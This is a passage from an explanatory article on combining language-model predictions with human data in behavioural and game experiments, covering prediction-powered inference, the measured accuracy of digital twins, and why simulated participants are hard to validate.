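The same sum can be written as 48 + (60 − 58). The human result goes up by 2 points because, judging by their questionnaires, the 400 players were slightly less cooperative than the other 10,000 people. The correction works even if the model is wrong on average. If it had predicted 90 and 88 percent instead of 60 and 58, the corrected estimate would still be 50.

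Whether the correction improves on the 400 players alone depends on the variance. Let Y be a person's choice (1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting), f the model's prediction, n the number of players and N the number of people with predictions only. The two variances are

people alone: Var(Y)/n

people and model: Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N.

With N at 10,000, the last term is tiny, so the method helps only if the model's errors, f − Y, vary less than the human choices do. Only errors that differ from person to person do harm, because an error that is the same for everyone has no variance.

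In this example, Var(Y) is 0.48 × 0.52, or about 0.25, and using the players' data alone gives a margin of error of 4.9 points. The table compares three models that all predict 58 percent cooperation among the players but differ in how often they mispredict individual players.

| Wrong predictions among the 400 players (%) | Variance of the errors | Margin of error (points) | Number of players who would give the same precision alone |
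|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 670 |
| 25 | 0.24 | 4.9 | 400 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 6.9 | 200 |

The first model is worth 270 extra players, the second adds nothing, and the third is as bad as discarding half the human data. Running one prompt 10,000 times, as in many simulated-player experiments, gives a result like the third model's, because the answers vary at random and can't match the differences between people. Predictions help only if they vary with something that also affects human choices, such as a player's background, their earlier moves, or the game's payoffs.

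Later versions of the method protect against bad models by giving the correction a weight λ:

estimate = 48 + λ × (60 − 58).

Researchers choose the λ that minimizes the variance. For the third model it is close to zero, so the estimate stays at 48 percent and the 400 players keep their full value. For the second it is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 49 percent. With the best λ, the model removes a fraction

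ρ² / (1 + n/N)

of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and choices. A correlation of 0.7 makes 400 players worth about 760, a correlation of 0.5 makes them worth about 530, and a correlation of 0.3 makes them worth only about 440.

Actual gains have been small. Hullman and colleagues report that *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, and the result was as precise as at most 11,275 human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues found gains of up to 14 percent using two large social surveys.

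Even with much better predictions, most of the money should go to people. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works through an invented experiment with a budget of $5,000, in which a human response costs $5 and a prediction costs 1 cent. The predictions correlate with the outcomes at roughly 0.64 to 0.77. The best plan uses 970 people instead of 1,000 and spends the remaining $150 on predictions for 7,500 simulated cases. This plan is as precise as an experiment with about 1,900 people and no predictions.

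### How well digital twins predict individuals

Studies of digital twins provide the best evidence on how strong these correlations are in practice. A digital twin is a language model that receives extensive information about a real person and answers as that person would.

Two early studies had encouraging results. Joon Sung Park and colleagues made simulated twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins reproduced people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Toubia and colleagues made twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions, and reported 88 percent on a similar measure. But a model can get many answers right without any information about the individual, because people often give the same answers.

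Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, checked for this by giving GPT-4.1 different amounts of information. 1,784 people from Toubia and colleagues' group took part in 19 new preregistered studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions for each person. Accuracy in the table is 100 percent minus the average distance between the person's answer and the model's, as a percentage of the scale.

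| Information about the person | Individual accuracy (%) | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9 | 0.00 |
| None | 73.4 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 75 percent is only 12 points above the 63 percent that random answers score. Hours of questions about each person made the model only 1.4 points more accurate than it was with no personal information, and its 0.2-point advantage over a model given only demographic facts was not statistically significant. The full twins were better at ranking people, but a correlation of 0.20 is still weak. In the example with 400 players, that correlation would make them as informative as about 415.

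Park and colleagues found a much higher correlation, but they correlated each person's answers with the twin's across questions, whereas Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people for each question. If almost everybody supports one policy and opposes another, a model that gives those two answers for everyone will do well on the first measure and fail on the second. Researchers who want to predict which players will defect need the second measure.

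The twins also predicted group averages inaccurately. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference was significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average answer of about ten real people would be roughly as accurate as that of the 1,784 twins, even though so many twins can give a very precise average.

Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation, 0.23, came from GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to 0. The correlations may be low partly because the questionnaires contain too little relevant information. Even when a conventional prediction program was trained on 650 people's answers to the same question it was tested on, its correlation with other people's answers stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen no human answers to that question, did as well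 as the program did when trained on about 180 people's answers, which is an advantage for someone who has a new question and no data.

According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, the study appeared in Science Advances. Gupta (2026) seems to cover the same study in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, published in Science News that September.

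Most of the outcomes in Peng and colleagues' study are attitudes and intentions, so they provide little direct evidence about strategic play, but some of the twins' errors would matter in games. The twins showed more knowledge than people, chose the rational answer more often, and were more likely to choose online content strategically to influence future recommendations. Their answers also correlated less with people's where one answer was more socially desirable, which is a bad sign for simulating people who lie or break promises. Honesty training may also make models less suited to simulating such people.

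Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) describes a smaller study, by researchers at MIT and other institutions, of whether twins can predict how people react when circumstances change. The researchers gave models interviews with 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and housing. The best model predicted people's current views with 77.6 percent accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best at predicting their answers in new situations, with 68.6 percent accuracy, while people were 85.7 percent consistent with their own answers two weeks later.

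The models had particular trouble predicting whether somebody would change their mind. When GPT-4o predicted a change of view on healthcare, it got the direction right 88.9 percent of the time, but it was only 49.4 percent accurate about whether a change would happen. Longer interviews didn't reliably improve predictions in new situations, and one model's accuracy fell from 61.8 to 59.0 percent as it received more interview material. The difficulty of predicting change matters for experiments that alter the rules of a game, because the experimenter usually wants to know who will respond and who will carry on as before.

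Simulated groups can also misrepresent how much people differ. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports for the Pew Research Center that simulated survey respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups, and that nearly all gave the same answer to some questions.

### Why games make the conditions harder to meet

For prediction-powered inference, the model must not have trained on the study's human answers, which researchers can ensure by recruiting new players. But new players alone don't show that a model's match with human play will extend to games nobody has played, because a model that has memorized the tested games may do worse on others. Peng and colleagues found an example outside games, where their twins showed a strong tendency to keep a preselected option, as people do, in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one.

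Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, call the stricter condition "no training leakage". They recommend using models with fixed, published weights and test material that appeared after the model's training ended. Manning and Horton consider the requirement that a test set be certain to be free of leakage "impossible to meet in practice", even for models with public weights. They avoid the need for such a test set by sampling games at random, but this works only for games on the list they sampled from.

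Variety matters more in games than in surveys because players react to each other. Peng and colleagues' digital twins gave less varied answers than people did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. If a quarter of people contribute nothing to a public goods game, a group of four has a 68 percent chance of including at least one of them, but four copies of an average contributor include none. Correcting the average contribution in the first round doesn't restore this variety, so researchers would need human data on whole groups. They would also have to count groups instead of players. If 400 people play in groups of four and see each other's moves, there are only 100 independent cases, and a margin of error based on 400 will usually be too small.

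The model also has to stay the same throughout the study. If the provider updates it after the 400 players have finished, and the new version predicts 65 percent cooperation for the other 10,000 people instead of 60, the corrected estimate rises from 50 to 55 even though human behavior hasn't changed. But stability isn't enough. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study by Jahn and colleagues that repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with people and with samples generated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing people's.

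Real stakes are the hardest condition to meet. A model loses nothing when it makes a bad bet or trusts a liar. The human sample can correct for this, but only for the stakes those people played for, which may have been just points. Supporters of simulation often recommend it for situations too dangerous, expensive or unethical to stage, such as a nuclear crisis, but these have no human sample to correct the model with.

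### Replacing participants

Researchers who replace participants with models usually show that a model matches people in one study, then treat the two as interchangeable in a related one. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation and accept it for exploratory work. But they object that even a very accurate model can lead to the wrong conclusion about an effect if its errors are related to whatever the researcher is studying.

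For example, someone who used Zhang and colleagues' forecasts in place of students would have got the overall cooperation rate right but wrongly concluded that the opponent's personality hardly mattered. Hullman and colleagues cite a similar demonstration by Egami and colleagues, in which labels that were 90 percent accurate produced 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

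To rule this out, a researcher would have to show that the model's errors leave the effect unchanged. Hullman and colleagues point out that anyone who could be sure of that would already know enough not to need the simulation. Ludwig and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion, that simulated subjects can "amplify – but not fully replace" a small sample of human responses. They found that the choice of model and the wording of the prompt could change the size and even the direction of an estimate. Their examples come from finance and political economy, but Cummins (2025) found a similar sensitivity in simulated survey samples, whose match with human data varied substantially across 252 defensible ways of building them.

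The case for simulation rests partly on cost and reach. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis et al., 2025) argues that simulations are already suitable for pilot and exploratory studies, and that wider use may soon be possible as models improve. Much testing remains, however. The paper reviews 53 comparisons between models and people, and according to Hullman and colleagues, only one of them compared models' predictions with human predictions on new scenarios.

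Manning and Horton argue, more ambitiously, that simulated agents can apply a theory to any situation described in words. They argue that a useful theory should predict behavior in new settings, but someone usually has to adapt it to each one by hand. They agree that no statistical method can guarantee success in an arbitrary new setting. Hullman and colleagues endorse Manning and Horton's random sampling of games as a way to estimate how well a model predicts.

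Much of the remaining disagreement arises because researchers compare simulation with different alternatives. If a researcher could run the experiment with people, a simulation that may be biased in unknown ways is a poor substitute. If nobody can run it in time, the alternative is a theory or someone's judgment, and Manning and Horton's agents predicted how people play new games better than the equilibrium prediction did. Expert judgment may be harder to improve on. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to forecast the results of five of their experiments, and the effect on people fell within the experts' margin of error in all five.

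An experimenter who wants to replace participants with simulated players usually needs to know how choices change when a rule changes. Manning and Horton's guarantee, however, concerns how much probability the agents give to people's choices on average. Their data could help to test whether the agents also predict the effects of rule changes. The 4,249 people were spread over 11 bonus rules, an average of nearly 400 per rule, which is enough to compare the differences between rules in human play with the differences the agents predicted.
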